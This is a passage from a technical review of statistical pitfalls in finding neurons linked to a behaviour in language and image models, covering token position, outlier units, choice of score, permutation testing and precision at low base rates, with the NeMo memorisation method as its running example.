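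| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Both neurons have the same mean activation, although the first spikes on one token and the second doesn't spike at all. Recording only the last token's activation misses the spike. Averaging also hides a spike more as the input gets longer. If the first neuron has the same spike in a 40-token input and an activation of 1 on the remaining 39 tokens, its mean is only 1.2. With a reference mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the neuron's mean activation is 4 standard deviations above the reference mean in the short input, but only 0.4 above it in the long one.

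The maximum keeps the spike, but it tends to be higher for long inputs because they have more tokens on which the neuron could spike. Suppose a neuron has a 1% chance of an unrelated spike on any token, independently of the others. The chance of at least one spike is about 4% in an input of four tokens and 98% in one of 400. If the behaviour examples are long and the reference inputs are short, the screen will flag this neuron only because of the difference in length.

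*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. Averaging a probe's scores over a long prompt can dilute a short harmful passage, so one of the paper's designs takes a weighted average over every window of ten adjacent tokens and uses the highest result. If the average within each window were unweighted, the neuron in the table would get 1.8 for its spike whether the input had 40 tokens or 400. A long input still has more windows, and so more chances of a high score, but a single stray spike has less influence than it would on a plain maximum.

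No method is best for every behaviour. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares the methods on truthfulness and sentiment in three models, using combinations of units instead of single neurons. The maximum did worse than the last token in all six cases. The mean did worse than the last token on truthfulness but about as well on sentiment, perhaps because a review expresses sentiment throughout. The comparison is biased towards the last token, because the researchers had fitted the combinations at that token. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, the last token worked best for detecting environmental content, while the maximum worked best for social and governance content.

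Researchers should therefore choose the position to suit the behaviour. When a model is choosing a word after "an", the last token is the obvious place to look. It works less well when the relevant processing happens earlier. Shilov and colleagues, who record only the final token, point out that in "2+5=" some neurons may process the numbers at earlier positions, where their method can't find them. If researchers use different methods for different behaviours, they can't easily compare the results. AlKhamissi and colleagues used the last token to find language units but the mean to find units for reasoning and for thinking about other people's beliefs. They found language units in every model and the other two kinds in only some. The change of method could explain part of that difference.

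### Units that are extreme on almost every input

Recording the last token has another hazard when the input is a complete sentence, because that token is often a full stop, and full stops can have massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) studies these activations, which are often several orders of magnitude larger than normal. They occur in a few entries of the residual stream, mostly on the first token and on separators such as full stops and newlines. In seven Llama and Qwen models, at least 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced them when placed first, so they depend much more on position than on meaning.

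An, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, found similar values in MLP neurons. In LLaMA2-7B, some activations reached about a thousand times the average, again on first tokens and tokens with little meaning. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports massive activations throughout the layers of an image-generating diffusion transformer. The size of these activations depends on the model's design. Sun and colleagues trained otherwise similar language models and found that adding a second normalisation step to each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520.

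A few such values can badly distort the mean and standard deviation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1,000 on the first token of every input, and elsewhere a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. During the behaviour, its activation on a later token is 6, which is a z-score of 10 if the reference set excludes first tokens. If the reference set instead includes every token of 100-token inputs, the mean rises to about 11 and the standard deviation to about 99. The z-score is then −0.05, so the screen misses the neuron.

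The same neuron can also produce a false positive. Its activation averaged over all tokens is about 11 on a 100-token input and 101 on a 10-token input. If the behaviour examples are short statements and the reference set is long web pages, the neuron appears to respond to the behaviour even though it responds only to the start of the text.

Other units are extreme on most inputs, whatever the token. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) examined the last layer of eight models. They called a unit an outlier dimension if its median activation was among the top 1% of absolute values in the layer. Each model had 4 to 38 outlier dimensions, with average z-scores from about 9 to 29.

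Those z-scores compare a unit with all the activations in its layer, not with its own normal range. A unit that is always high scores near zero when compared with its own range, but it can still rank first if the researcher ranks neurons by raw differences. A 1% change in an activation of 1,000 is a difference of 10, which is more than many neurons' entire range.

Flagging one of these units by mistake is especially misleading because ablating it can damage the whole model. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues showed this for earlier language models in *BERT Busters* (2021). They looked for positions in each layer's output with unusually large normalisation weights, usually at least three standard deviations from the mean. RoBERTa had two such positions. Disabling them in all twelve layers changed only 48 weights but raised the model's prediction error from 1.99 to 7.85, while disabling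 random positions raised it to 2.00. In BERT-base, disabling two positions lowered the score on one task by 44 points.

The effect of removing outlier dimensions varies more among newer models. Macocco and colleagues found that zeroing 38 outlier dimensions in Qwen-14B cut its accuracy at predicting the next word from 49.9% to 32.2%, while zeroing all four outlier dimensions in OPT-13B made almost no difference. Removing random units did not change accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points in any model. In most of the models, the outlier dimensions help to predict very common words such as "the", so removing these dimensions could disrupt almost any behaviour that involves text.

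Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, use this point to criticise the language-network study. A method that looks for large differences in activation may pick up units whose activations are generally large, and zeroing those units would produce gibberish whether or not they had anything to do with language. The comparison with random units doesn't rule this out, because a random selection will contain few or no such units.

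Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested for this problem. They took only grammatical sentences, relabelled half of them "ungrammatical", and selected units from two separate parts of the data. If the test always favoured units with large or highly variable activations, the two selections should have been similar, but they overlapped by only about 1%. So a large activation alone does not get a unit selected. This does not fully answer the objection, because relabelling also removes any real difference between the two sets. A unit whose activation is always large might respond slightly but consistently to the difference between sentences and non-words, be selected for that reason, and then cause general damage when ablated. A better control would be to ablate units with equally large activations that the test did not select.

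This objection applies less to the search for memorised images. Hintersdorf and colleagues add highly active neurons to their outliers, and some of these could be active on every prompt, but their ablations did little damage to other images.

To exclude extreme values, the researcher can start by dropping the first token, special markers and separators from both sets before computing anything, unless the behaviour occurs at those tokens. To find units that are always extreme, the researcher can run a broad sample through the model and list the units that meet Macocco and colleagues' definition. The researcher can also split the reference set at random and screen one half against the other. Any neuron that this check flags repeatedly is responding to something other than the behaviour.

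These units are better kept on a separate list than discarded, since they may still contribute to the behaviour. Shilov and colleagues did something similar with neurons that ranked among the five most important in their layer, by activation times gradient, for more than 20% of prompts. They removed 17 of these "always on" neurons from their groups, but left them running when they switched off the other neurons in a layer.

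## Scoring neurons and setting a threshold

After recording every neuron's activation on every input, the researcher needs a rule for deciding which activations are unusual. The z-score suits a neuron whose activations cluster around an average. But many neurons stay near zero on most inputs and are strongly active on a few. Such a neuron gets a high z-score whenever it is active, whatever the reason, and raising the threshold doesn't fix this.

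### Four scores for one neuron

Suppose a neuron's average activation during the behaviour is 4, and its activations on ten reference inputs are:

0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 6.4

Nine of these are close to 1 and one is much higher. The table gives four possible scores, with and without the high value.

| Score | Formula | All ten inputs | Without the 6.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z-score | (activation − mean) / standard deviation | 1.5 | 14.1 |
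| Difference of means | behaviour mean − reference mean | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Robust z-score | (activation − median) / (1.4826 × MAD) | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Empirical quantile | share of reference activations at least as high | 1 in 10 | 0 in 9 |

The z-score changes most. The single 6.4 raises the standard deviation from 0.22 to 1.65, so an activation of 4 no longer looks unusual, an effect statisticians call masking. The robust z-score avoids this by using the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the activations from their own median. Here the MAD is 0.2 with or without the 6.4. Leys, Klein and colleagues (2013) recommend the MAD over the standard deviation for this reason, and note that researchers still commonly flag anything more than three standard deviations from the mean.

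The factor of 1.4826 makes the MAD match the standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. The robust score assumes that a neuron's activations usually vary around a typical value. If more than half of the reference activations are exactly zero, the median and the MAD are both zero, and the formula divides by zero. If more than half are merely close to zero, the MAD is tiny, and a slight rise in activation can produce a very large score.

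The difference of means assumes nothing about the shape of the activation distributions, but it ignores their spread, so a neuron that ranges from 0 to 40 will usually outrank one that ranges from 0 to 1. It works better for shortlisting neurons before a second test. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) use it to pick neurons for a concept, then test how well those neurons' activations can be used to distinguish new inputs that contain the concept from those that don't.

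The empirical quantile also works for a distribution of any shape, if the reference inputs are a fair sample of normal ones. However, it needs many inputs. With 1,000 reference inputs, it can't distinguish an activation that occurs once in 2,000 inputs from one that occurs once in a million. It also gives the same result for an activation just above the reference maximum and one ten times higher.

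When there are many behaviour inputs, a researcher can also use ranks to score a neuron by average precision, as *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) does. The method sorts all the inputs by the neuron's activation. At each input that has the concept, it computes the share of inputs up to and including that one that have it, and then it averages those shares. If the only two inputs with the concept rank first and third, the score is (1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83.

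### How many neurons pass by chance

If the activations of each of Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 MLP neurons followed a normal distribution, about 0.27% of each neuron's activations would lie more than three standard deviations from its mean. On one ordinary input, about 1,239 neurons would therefore pass an absolute z-score threshold of 3 by chance. Only about 0.26 would pass a threshold of 5, or roughly one neuron for every four inputs, so 5 is a fairly strict threshold under this assumption.

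Without the assumption, the threshold may not be strict. Chebyshev's inequality holds for every distribution with a finite standard deviation, and it allows up to 1/k² of the values to lie k or more standard deviations from the mean. For k = 5, that is up to 4%, or 18,350 neurons on an average input. The expected number of chance outliers therefore lies between a fraction of one and 18,350, depending on the shape of the activations' distribution.

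Two statistics help describe that shape. Skew is the average of the cubed z-scores and is zero for a symmetrical distribution. Kurtosis is the average of the z-scores raised to the fourth power. It equals 3 for a normal distribution and is higher when a few extreme values account for much of the spread. Some papers subtract 3 so that a normal distribution scores zero.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, measured the skew and kurtosis of neuron activations across 100 million tokens. They compared models that differed only in their random seed and looked for neurons that responded to the same inputs in each. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons had such counterparts. These neurons had very high skew and kurtosis, while the others usually had a skew near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, as in a normal distribution.

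Gurnee and colleagues measured each neuron's total before the non-linear function, which changes the shape of the distribution, so their result doesn't show that normal-based thresholds suit most neurons after the function. Suppose a neuron's total follows a normal distribution with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the function turns negative totals into zero. A total of 1 has a z-score of 3. After the function, the neuron's mean is 0.008 and its standard deviation is 0.075, so the same response has a z-score of 13. About 0.85% of inputs would now pass a threshold of 5. If all 458,752 neurons behaved this way, about 3,900 would pass on an average input.

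Neurons in current models work differently, because a gate multiplies two numbers, but their activations are not normally distributed either. In the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models that Shabalin and Piotrowski studied, a neuron's activations typically have a sharp peak at zero and long tails on both sides. They illustrate this with only one neuron, so it is hard to say how much the tails vary from neuron to neuron.

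Activations in other parts of a network can be closer to a normal distribution. In GPT-2's residual stream, Haider and colleagues found an average skew of about 0 and an average kurtosis between 3.0 and 3.9 on five datasets. They also report that nearly all entries pass a normality test, but the test allows a 10% deviation. An entry that was normally distributed on 99% of inputs and shifted by five standard deviations on the rest would still pass, and an outlier screen depends on those rare inputs.

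### Rarely active neurons score highest

Consider a neuron that outputs 1 on a share p of the reference inputs and 0 on the rest. Its mean is p and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Whenever the neuron is active, its z-score is therefore:

z = (1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p) / p)

| Share of reference inputs on which the neuron is active | z-score when active |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0 |
| 1 in 26 (3.8%) | 5.0 |
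| 1% | 9.9 |
| 0.1% | 31.6 |
| 0.01% | 100.0 |

If a neuron outputs either 0 or 1, its z-score when active depends only on how rarely it is active. The score would be the same if the neuron output 100 instead of 1, and it doesn't show what activated the neuron. Real activations vary more smoothly, but the closer a neuron comes to this on-off pattern, the more its z-score measures rarity.

Z-scores favour neurons that are rarely active, which can easily mislead a search because almost any input contains something rare. Suppose the target behaviour is making false medical statements, and one of the inputs is "Insulin raises blood sugar". A neuron that responds to the word "insulin" and is active on 0.01% of the reference inputs gets a z-score of 100. A neuron that responds to false statements of every kind and is active on 5% of the reference inputs gets 4.4. A threshold of 5 would therefore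 select the insulin neuron and miss the one that responds to false statements.

Wang, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Emergence*, deliberately used this property to detect neurons that respond to a single feature. They scored each neuron by its squared z-score, partly because a high value implies that the neuron is seldom active. That may be reasonable when any specialised neuron will do, but it is a problem when the researcher wants the neurons for one particular behaviour.

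Varied inputs help to separate neurons for the behaviour from neurons for particular words. Suppose only one of 50 false medical statements mentions insulin. The insulin neuron's average z-score is then about 2, but a neuron for a rarer word, active on one reference input in a million, would average about 20 if that word also appeared in one statement. The median is safer because it is about zero for both word neurons, while the neuron for false statements still has a median of 4.4 if it is active on all 50. Counting the inputs on which each neuron passes the threshold has much the same effect.

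Neither approach removes a neuron that responds to something all 50 inputs share, such as medical vocabulary. Removing such a neuron requires a better-matched reference set.

The formula also explains masking. If the behaviour occurs on more than 1 in 26 reference inputs, a neuron that is active only during the behaviour scores below 5. At 5% it scores 4.4, and at 10% it scores 3. A perfectly specific neuron can fail the screen because the reference set contains too many examples of the behaviour. As NeMo lowers its threshold, it would eventually select such a neuron, but only after selecting every neuron with a higher score.

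Small samples cause the same problem if the researcher includes the input under test when computing the mean and standard deviation. With 20 inputs, the highest possible score is √19, or about 4.4, which occurs when a neuron is active on only one of them. A threshold of 5 would therefore never flag anything.

If the researcher can identify the behaviour, removing examples of it from the reference set solves the masking. The robust z-score doesn't help with on-off neurons, since their median absolute deviation (MAD) is zero. The empirical quantile works better because it directly measures how often an activation occurs. A neuron that is active on 1% of inputs gets "1 in 100" instead of a misleadingly high z-score of 9.9. A quantile threshold also limits the number of chance outliers, whatever the shape of the activation distribution. If each neuron passes only on activations that occur on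 at most 0.1% of normal inputs, an average of at most about 459 of Llama's neurons will pass per normal input.

### Informative activations that are not extreme

An outlier screen can also miss a neuron whose activation during the behaviour falls in the middle of its range. Suppose a neuron's activation is about 1 on sports news, 2 on business news and 3 on political news, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each subject. If the subjects are equally common, its overall mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 0.84. Its typical z-score is then 0 on business news and 1.2 on political news. The neuron distinguishes the subjects almost perfectly, yet no z-score threshold would flag it for business news.

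Haider and colleagues found something like this in GPT-2, although the ranges usually overlapped more. Of 11 units that were highly active for every class in a dataset, most had partly separate activation ranges for different classes. For some units, the ranges overlapped almost completely. One, for example, responded to four classes of news with nearly identical activations. The researchers then built NeuronLens, which zeroes a unit only while its activation lies in the range typical of the target concept. This reduced unintended damage to other concepts by up to 25 percentage points compared with zeroing the unit on every input, and it affected the target concept about as much.

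Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had the same problem with MLP neurons in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. They described each of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's 458,752 neurons from the texts that activated it most. But in some cases, the neurons that mattered most for a behaviour had activations outside the top percentile, so their descriptions might not cover what they were doing at the time.

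Extreme values are still a reasonable place to start, because they are easier to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten text excerpts for each of two neurons and asked which neuron a further excerpt belonged to. The model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features, which are units in a separately trained replacement for the layer, when the excerpts came from the neurons' highest activations. It did noticeably worse with neurons than with transcoder features when the excerpts covered the whole range of activation.

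The same study shows how scores that ignore extremes can mislead. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neurons in Gemma 3 4B that detect 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", using controls that contained only one word of the pair. In each of the first six layers, the best single neuron ranked a random example above a random control between 85% and 89% of the time on average. But the web text that most activated the chosen neuron did not contain the pair in any of the 1,500 cases. Although these neurons separated examples from controls fairly well, something other than the pair activated them most strongly.

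A researcher can use mutual information to find neurons whose mid-range activations are informative about the behaviour. It measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the behaviour, and it is zero only if the two are independent. Pospelov and colleagues used it to search for relationships between brain cells and behaviour in mice. With linear correlation, which measures straight-line relationships, they detected only 54% of the relationships they found with mutual information.

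### Calibrating the threshold by shuffling

For any score, researchers can measure how often it flags neurons when there is nothing to find. In a famous example of what happens without this check, neuroscientists in 2009 put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the error with BERT, an early language model, using random weights. The model had learned nothing, but some of its activation patterns still correlated "significantly" with the sentiment of film reviews.

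A permutation test guards against this:

1. Score every neuron with the real labels, "behaviour" and "reference".
2. Shuffle the labels among the inputs and score every neuron again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times. Call the number of shuffles B.
4. For each neuron, compute p = (1 + number of shuffles with a score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

This p-value estimates how often a score that high would arise if the labels were unrelated to the neuron's activations. It doesn't require the activations to be normally distributed, since the shuffled scores come from the same neuron. A neuron that is active on one input in a thousand will sometimes score very highly under shuffled labels too, which raises its p-value.

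Testing so many neurons produces false positives. With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), or about 0.001 for 1,000 shuffles, and about 458 of Llama's neurons would reach it by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the desired error rate by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of even one false positive at 5% would require a p-value below about 0.00000011 for each neuron, which takes about 9.2 million shuffles.

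A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged neurons that were flagged by mistake. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank j at which the p-value is no more than (j/m) × q, where q is the acceptable rate, and flags every neuron up to that rank. Suppose there are ten neurons, q is 10%, and the smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.025 and 0.045, with the rest above 0.3. The limits for the first four ranks are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, so the procedure flags three neurons. A Bonferroni correction at the 10% level would flag two.

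Even this procedure needs many shuffles in a large model. With 1,000 shuffles and q at 5%, it could not flag any of Llama's neurons unless at least 9,166 of them reached the smallest possible p-value.

Two other options need less computation. The first is to compare totals. If 400 neurons pass a threshold with the real labels and an average of 40 pass with shuffled labels, about 10% of the 400 are probably there by chance. The second is to record the highest score of any neuron in each shuffle and flag only neurons whose real score beats 95% of those maxima. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) uses this kind of test to compare 1,089 locations in a language model. A thousand shuffles are enough, however many neurons there are. But the test works better with rank-based scores than with z-scores, because a few rarely active neurons may produce most of the maximum z-scores and set an unreasonably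 high threshold for the others.

None of this is routine yet. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, lists multiple-testing methods for screening thousands of neurons among the things statisticians could still develop.

### What the mouse recordings add

Pospelov and colleagues calibrated INTENSE, a method that tests each recorded neuron against 17 aspects of a mouse's behaviour, such as its speed or its contact with an object. Neural activity and behaviour both change slowly, so neighbouring moments are not independent evidence. In simulated recordings, 5% of the neuron–behaviour pairs were truly related. Standard tests that ignored the dependence between moments produced mostly false detections, and on average only 6% to 13% of the pairs they detected were real.

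INTENSE therefore shifts the whole behaviour record in time relative to the neural record, moving the part that runs past the end to the beginning. This keeps the timing patterns within each record but breaks the link between them. A neuron-behaviour pair must first score higher unshifted than in any of 100 random shifts. It is then tested against about 2,400 to 3,600 more shifts. No more than four of these may match its real score, and a curve fitted to the shifted scores must give a p-value below 0.001.

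The team then ran the full procedure on three kinds of data with no real relationships. The table shows how many pairs per thousand passed.

| Criteria | Behaviour shifted in time | Neurons and behaviour from different mice | Simulated neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| p < 0.001, no search over delays | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| p < 0.001, best delay chosen | 5.1 | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| Best delay chosen, plus a minimum effect | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.06 |

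A p-value threshold of 0.001 should let through about one false neuron-behaviour pair per thousand. The real rate was several times higher when INTENSE searched for the delay between neural activity and behaviour that gave the highest score, because it didn't repeat that search on the shifted data. A researcher studying a language model can make the same mistake by trying a neuron's last-token, mean and maximum activation and keeping whichever scores highest, without repeating that selection in every shuffle.

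The minimum effect was a mutual information 0.04 bits above its chance level, roughly equivalent to a correlation of 0.23. This requirement removed most of the remaining false pairs, and Pospelov and colleagues estimate that only 2% to 3% of the 9,598 accepted pairs are false. An outlier screen could also require a minimum change in activation, which would exclude neurons that pass only because their standard deviation is tiny.

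These error rates would be more of a problem in a large language model. At 0.45 per thousand, screening Llama's 458,752 neurons for a single behaviour would flag about 206 by chance, possibly far more than the number truly involved.

Text has a similar timing problem because neighbouring tokens share a subject and a style. Shuffling labels token by token would treat 100 tokens from one document as 100 independent observations, so it is better to shuffle the labels of whole documents. The same applies to groups of related inputs. For example, *Readable, Faithful, Used* reports causal experiments with 20 questions about each of 12 pairs of personas, and it computes p-values from the 12 pairs instead of treating the 240 items as independent.

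Shuffling labels tests only whether the neuron responds differently to the two sets of inputs. If the behaviour inputs are longer than the reference inputs, a neuron that responds to length will pass. A stricter comparison uses the same network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained simple classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations. They did much better than guessing in every layer of the trained model, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from the results for 100 copies with random weights. The classifiers could apparently succeed by using differences in wording, whether or not BERT had learned anything about sentiment.

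### Choosing and evaluating neurons on separate inputs

Even with a well-calibrated threshold, the flagged neurons' scores will be too high, because the screen selects neurons partly for scores that chance has raised. This effect is called the winner's curse. Suppose none of Llama's neurons is connected with a behaviour, and their z-scores are independent and normally distributed. Averaged over 20 behaviour inputs, the highest-scoring neuron would still be about one standard deviation above its normal level. On 20 new inputs, its expected average would be zero.

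Wu and colleagues found that neurons with a real connection to the behaviour also appear weaker on new inputs. The remedy is to choose the neurons and the threshold on one set of inputs, then measure how well they work on another. The second set needs new reference inputs as well as new behaviour inputs, because chance features of the reference set can also raise a neuron's score.

The split has to keep similar inputs on the same side. If the researcher builds 1,000 sentences from four templates and divides them at random, a neuron that responds to the wording of one template will do equally well on both halves. *Readable, Faithful, Used* avoids this by choosing locations on three templates and scoring them on the fourth. It also repeats the selection on random halves of the data 200 times to show how much the results depend on a lucky split.

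Requiring a neuron to pass in both halves of the data is a useful extra filter, but it doesn't replace a correction for multiple tests. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) counts a small block of brain tissue as significant only if it reaches p < 0.05 in each half. If the halves were independent, 0.25% of unrelated units would still pass by chance, or about 1,147 of Llama's neurons.

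Every choice that affects the result should be made using the selection data, not the test data. In a comparison covering 113 tasks, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked their neurons on training inputs but reported the layer that did best on the test inputs for each task. This probably raised the scores somewhat. It matters less for their comparison with transcoders, which got the same advantage, than for estimating how well a single neuron detects a concept.

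The threshold is another such choice. If a researcher tries thresholds of 3, 4 and 5 and reports whichever gives the most convincing list, the test inputs no longer provide independent evidence. *How to Classify, Detect, and Manage Univariate and Multivariate Outliers* (Leys et al., 2019) recommends recording the rule for outliers before analysing the data (preregistration). For a neuron screen, the record would need to include the threshold, the reference set, the token position and the score, because changing any of them can change the list.

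## When the behaviour is rare

Suppose a screen flags every input that shows the target behaviour and 1% of all other inputs. If half the inputs show the behaviour, 99% of the flags are correct. If only one input in 1,000 shows it, 91% of the flags are wrong. The screen is the same in both cases, but in the second, inputs without the behaviour outnumber those with it by 999 to 1.

A rare behaviour can also leave a researcher with only a handful of examples. The researcher is then more likely to flag neurons that fit those examples by chance, and the examples may be unusual for reasons unrelated to the behaviour.

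### Calculating precision

Precision depends on the base rate (b), the false positive rate among inputs (f) and the detection rate (d), which is the share of inputs with the behaviour that the screen flags. Out of N inputs, b × N show the behaviour, and the screen correctly flags d × b × N of them. It also wrongly flags f × (1 − b) × N of the rest. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags cancels N:

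precision = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

The calculation is quicker with odds. A flag multiplies an input's odds of showing the behaviour by d/f. In the example above, d/f is 100, so odds of 1 to 999 become 100 to 999, or about a 1 in 11 chance.

When the behaviour is rare, most flags are correct only if the false positive rate is below about the detection rate multiplied by the behaviour's base rate. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, even a screen that detects every case needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 9,000 or lower for 90% of its flags to be correct.

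### NeMo on ordinary prompts

Hintersdorf and colleagues ran NeMo on 500 captions that Stable Diffusion had not memorised, separate from the 50,000 they had used to set the memorisation threshold. NeMo returned no neurons for 442 of the 500 captions and a median of 62 neurons for the other 58. That is a false positive rate of 11.6% per caption, but with only 500 captions the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 15%.

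The middle column of the table assumes that NeMo returns neurons for every memorised prompt. The last column is for the memorisation score alone, at the stricter setting, which flags 1% of ordinary prompts and 87.6% of memorised ones.

| Share of prompts that are memorised | Precision of NeMo | Precision of the stricter score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 8% |

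In a collection of 100,000 prompts with 100 memorised ones, NeMo would return neurons for those 100 and for about 11,600 others. In such a collection, a list of neurons from NeMo would be poor evidence that a prompt is memorised. Hintersdorf and colleagues designed NeMo for prompts already known to be memorised, so in its intended use there are no ordinary prompts to flag.

The false positives probably come more from the memorisation score than from the z-scores. An ordinary prompt might have a memorisation score of 0.36, close to the average. NeMo ablates any neurons with z-scores beyond 5 and recomputes the score. If the score is still below 0.428, the search stops. Refinement then switches the neurons back on, and because the score stays below 0.428, NeMo drops them all and returns nothing, even if one of them had a z-score of 10.

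For an ordinary prompt with a score of 0.45, NeMo keeps lowering its z-score threshold and adding highly active neurons until the score drops below 0.428. Refinement can't discard all of these neurons, because switching them all back on would raise the score back to 0.45. NeMo therefore returns at least one neuron, even if none had an unusual activation.

The important quantity is therefore the number of ordinary prompts that score above 0.428. That threshold is only one standard deviation above their average, so about 16% of them, or 79 out of 500, would exceed it if the scores followed a normal distribution. The actual figure of 58 is fairly close. The pseudocode uses the same threshold differently, discarding any seed whose first step has a similarity below 0.428 to every other seed's. For most ordinary prompts, that would leave nothing to compare. Checking whether the 58 prompts are the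 ones with the highest scores would test this explanation directly.

A higher threshold should therefore help. With a normal distribution, only 2.3% of ordinary prompts would exceed a threshold of 0.498, which is two standard deviations above the mean. The ablations on memorised prompts worked almost as well at this threshold.

A long list of neurons is some evidence of a false positive. The median list has 62 neurons for these ordinary prompts, 21 for template prompts and 4 for verbatim prompts. But about a third of template prompts also have lists of 50 or more, so a long list doesn't rule out memorisation.

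The same result looks much better as a rate per neuron. If the 58 prompts had an average of 62 flagged neurons each, NeMo flagged about 3,600 of the 2.9 million possible pairs of prompt and neuron, or 0.12%. That rate is correct, but a user can't learn from it how often NeMo will return a list of "memorisation neurons" for an ordinary prompt.

### How often image generators copy

A researcher needs a base rate to know which row of the table applies. The best-known figures come from Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. They generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data. Using a strict pixel-distance rule, they found near-copies of 94 training images. Inspection by eye raised the total to 109, or about one for every 3,200 captions.

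Other searches give very different rates. The table combines figures from Carlini and colleagues with a comparison from *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni, 2025). All the searches used Stable Diffusion except the two marked Imagen, which is a Google model.

| Prompts | Number tried | Copied images found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions of the most duplicated images | 350,000 | 109 | 1 in 3,200 |
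| Captions with the strongest signs of memorisation, from 2 million duplicated pairs | 30,000 | 153 | 1 in 196 |
| Random captions from a subset used late in training | 9,000 | 170 | 1 in 53 |
| Short product phrases, such as "area rug" | 108 | 67 | 43 phrases gave a copy |
| Captions of the most duplicated images (Imagen) | 1,000 | 23 | 1 in 43 |
| Captions of the most unusual images | 10,000 | 0 | none found |
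| Captions of the most unusual images (Imagen) | 500 | 3 | 1 in 167 |

Much of the variation comes from how the researchers chose the prompts. The search that found 153 copies started from 2 million pairs of images and captions and kept the 30,000 that looked most promising. If the discarded pairs contained no copies, the rate among the 2 million would be about 1 in 13,000. The product phrases did well because online shops reuse the same product photograph with different designs, and Yarkoni and colleagues tried each phrase with several patterns and many seeds, generating about 100 pictures per phrase.

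The number of copies found also depends on how a copy is defined. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, studied 61 images that other researchers had identified as memorised by Stable Diffusion v1.4. They found copies of only 5 when they compared pixels. When they used SSCD similarity, which also detects a copied layout, 39 of the 61 had at least one generated picture that scored above 0.5.

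The rate of memorisation in one model may not apply to another. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, reports that removing near-duplicates from the training data cut potentially memorised examples fivefold. A search that finds no cases also doesn't prove that the rate is zero. Hintersdorf and colleagues found no properly memorised prompts in Stable Diffusion v2, but Majhi and Bagchi used a list of 219 for Stable Diffusion 2, most of them apparently template copies.

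None of these searches drew a random sample of what people type, so it is best to report precision at several plausible base rates and give the source of each. At the rate Carlini and colleagues found, NeMo's precision would be about 0.3%, with roughly 40,600 false positives alongside the 109 memorised prompts. These figures are approximate, because heavily duplicated captions may have a different false positive rate from the 500 that Hintersdorf and colleagues tested.

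High precision is possible even when the base rate is low. Carlini and colleagues generated 500 pictures per caption and predicted that an image was memorised only if at least 10 of them were nearly identical. By ranking these groups by how similar their pictures were, they could identify 50 memorised images with no false positives. This required generating 175 million pictures. Running a quick screen first and generating full pictures only for the prompts it flags takes less compute.

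### A handful of examples

Even with perfect labels, a researcher with few examples can't rule out coincidence. Suppose there are 8 behaviour inputs and 8 controls, and a neuron's activation is higher on every behaviour input than on any control. There are 12,870 ways to choose which 8 of the 16 inputs have the highest activations. If the neuron has nothing to do with the behaviour, each choice is equally likely, so the chance of this result is 1 in 12,870. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so about 36 would show this pattern by chance.

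| Behaviour inputs | Controls | Chance per unrelated neuron | Expected number of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,001 | 458 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1 in 501,501 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1 in 168 million | 0.003 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 in 12,870 | 36 |
| 8 | 24 | 1 in 10.5 million | 0.04 |

Extra controls are usually easy to find, and adding 16 to the 8-and-8 design cuts the expected number of chance separations from 36 to 0.04. With only 8 inputs of each kind, about 2,300 unrelated neurons will pass if the standard is relaxed so that a neuron qualifies when at least 7 of its 8 highest activations are on behaviour inputs.

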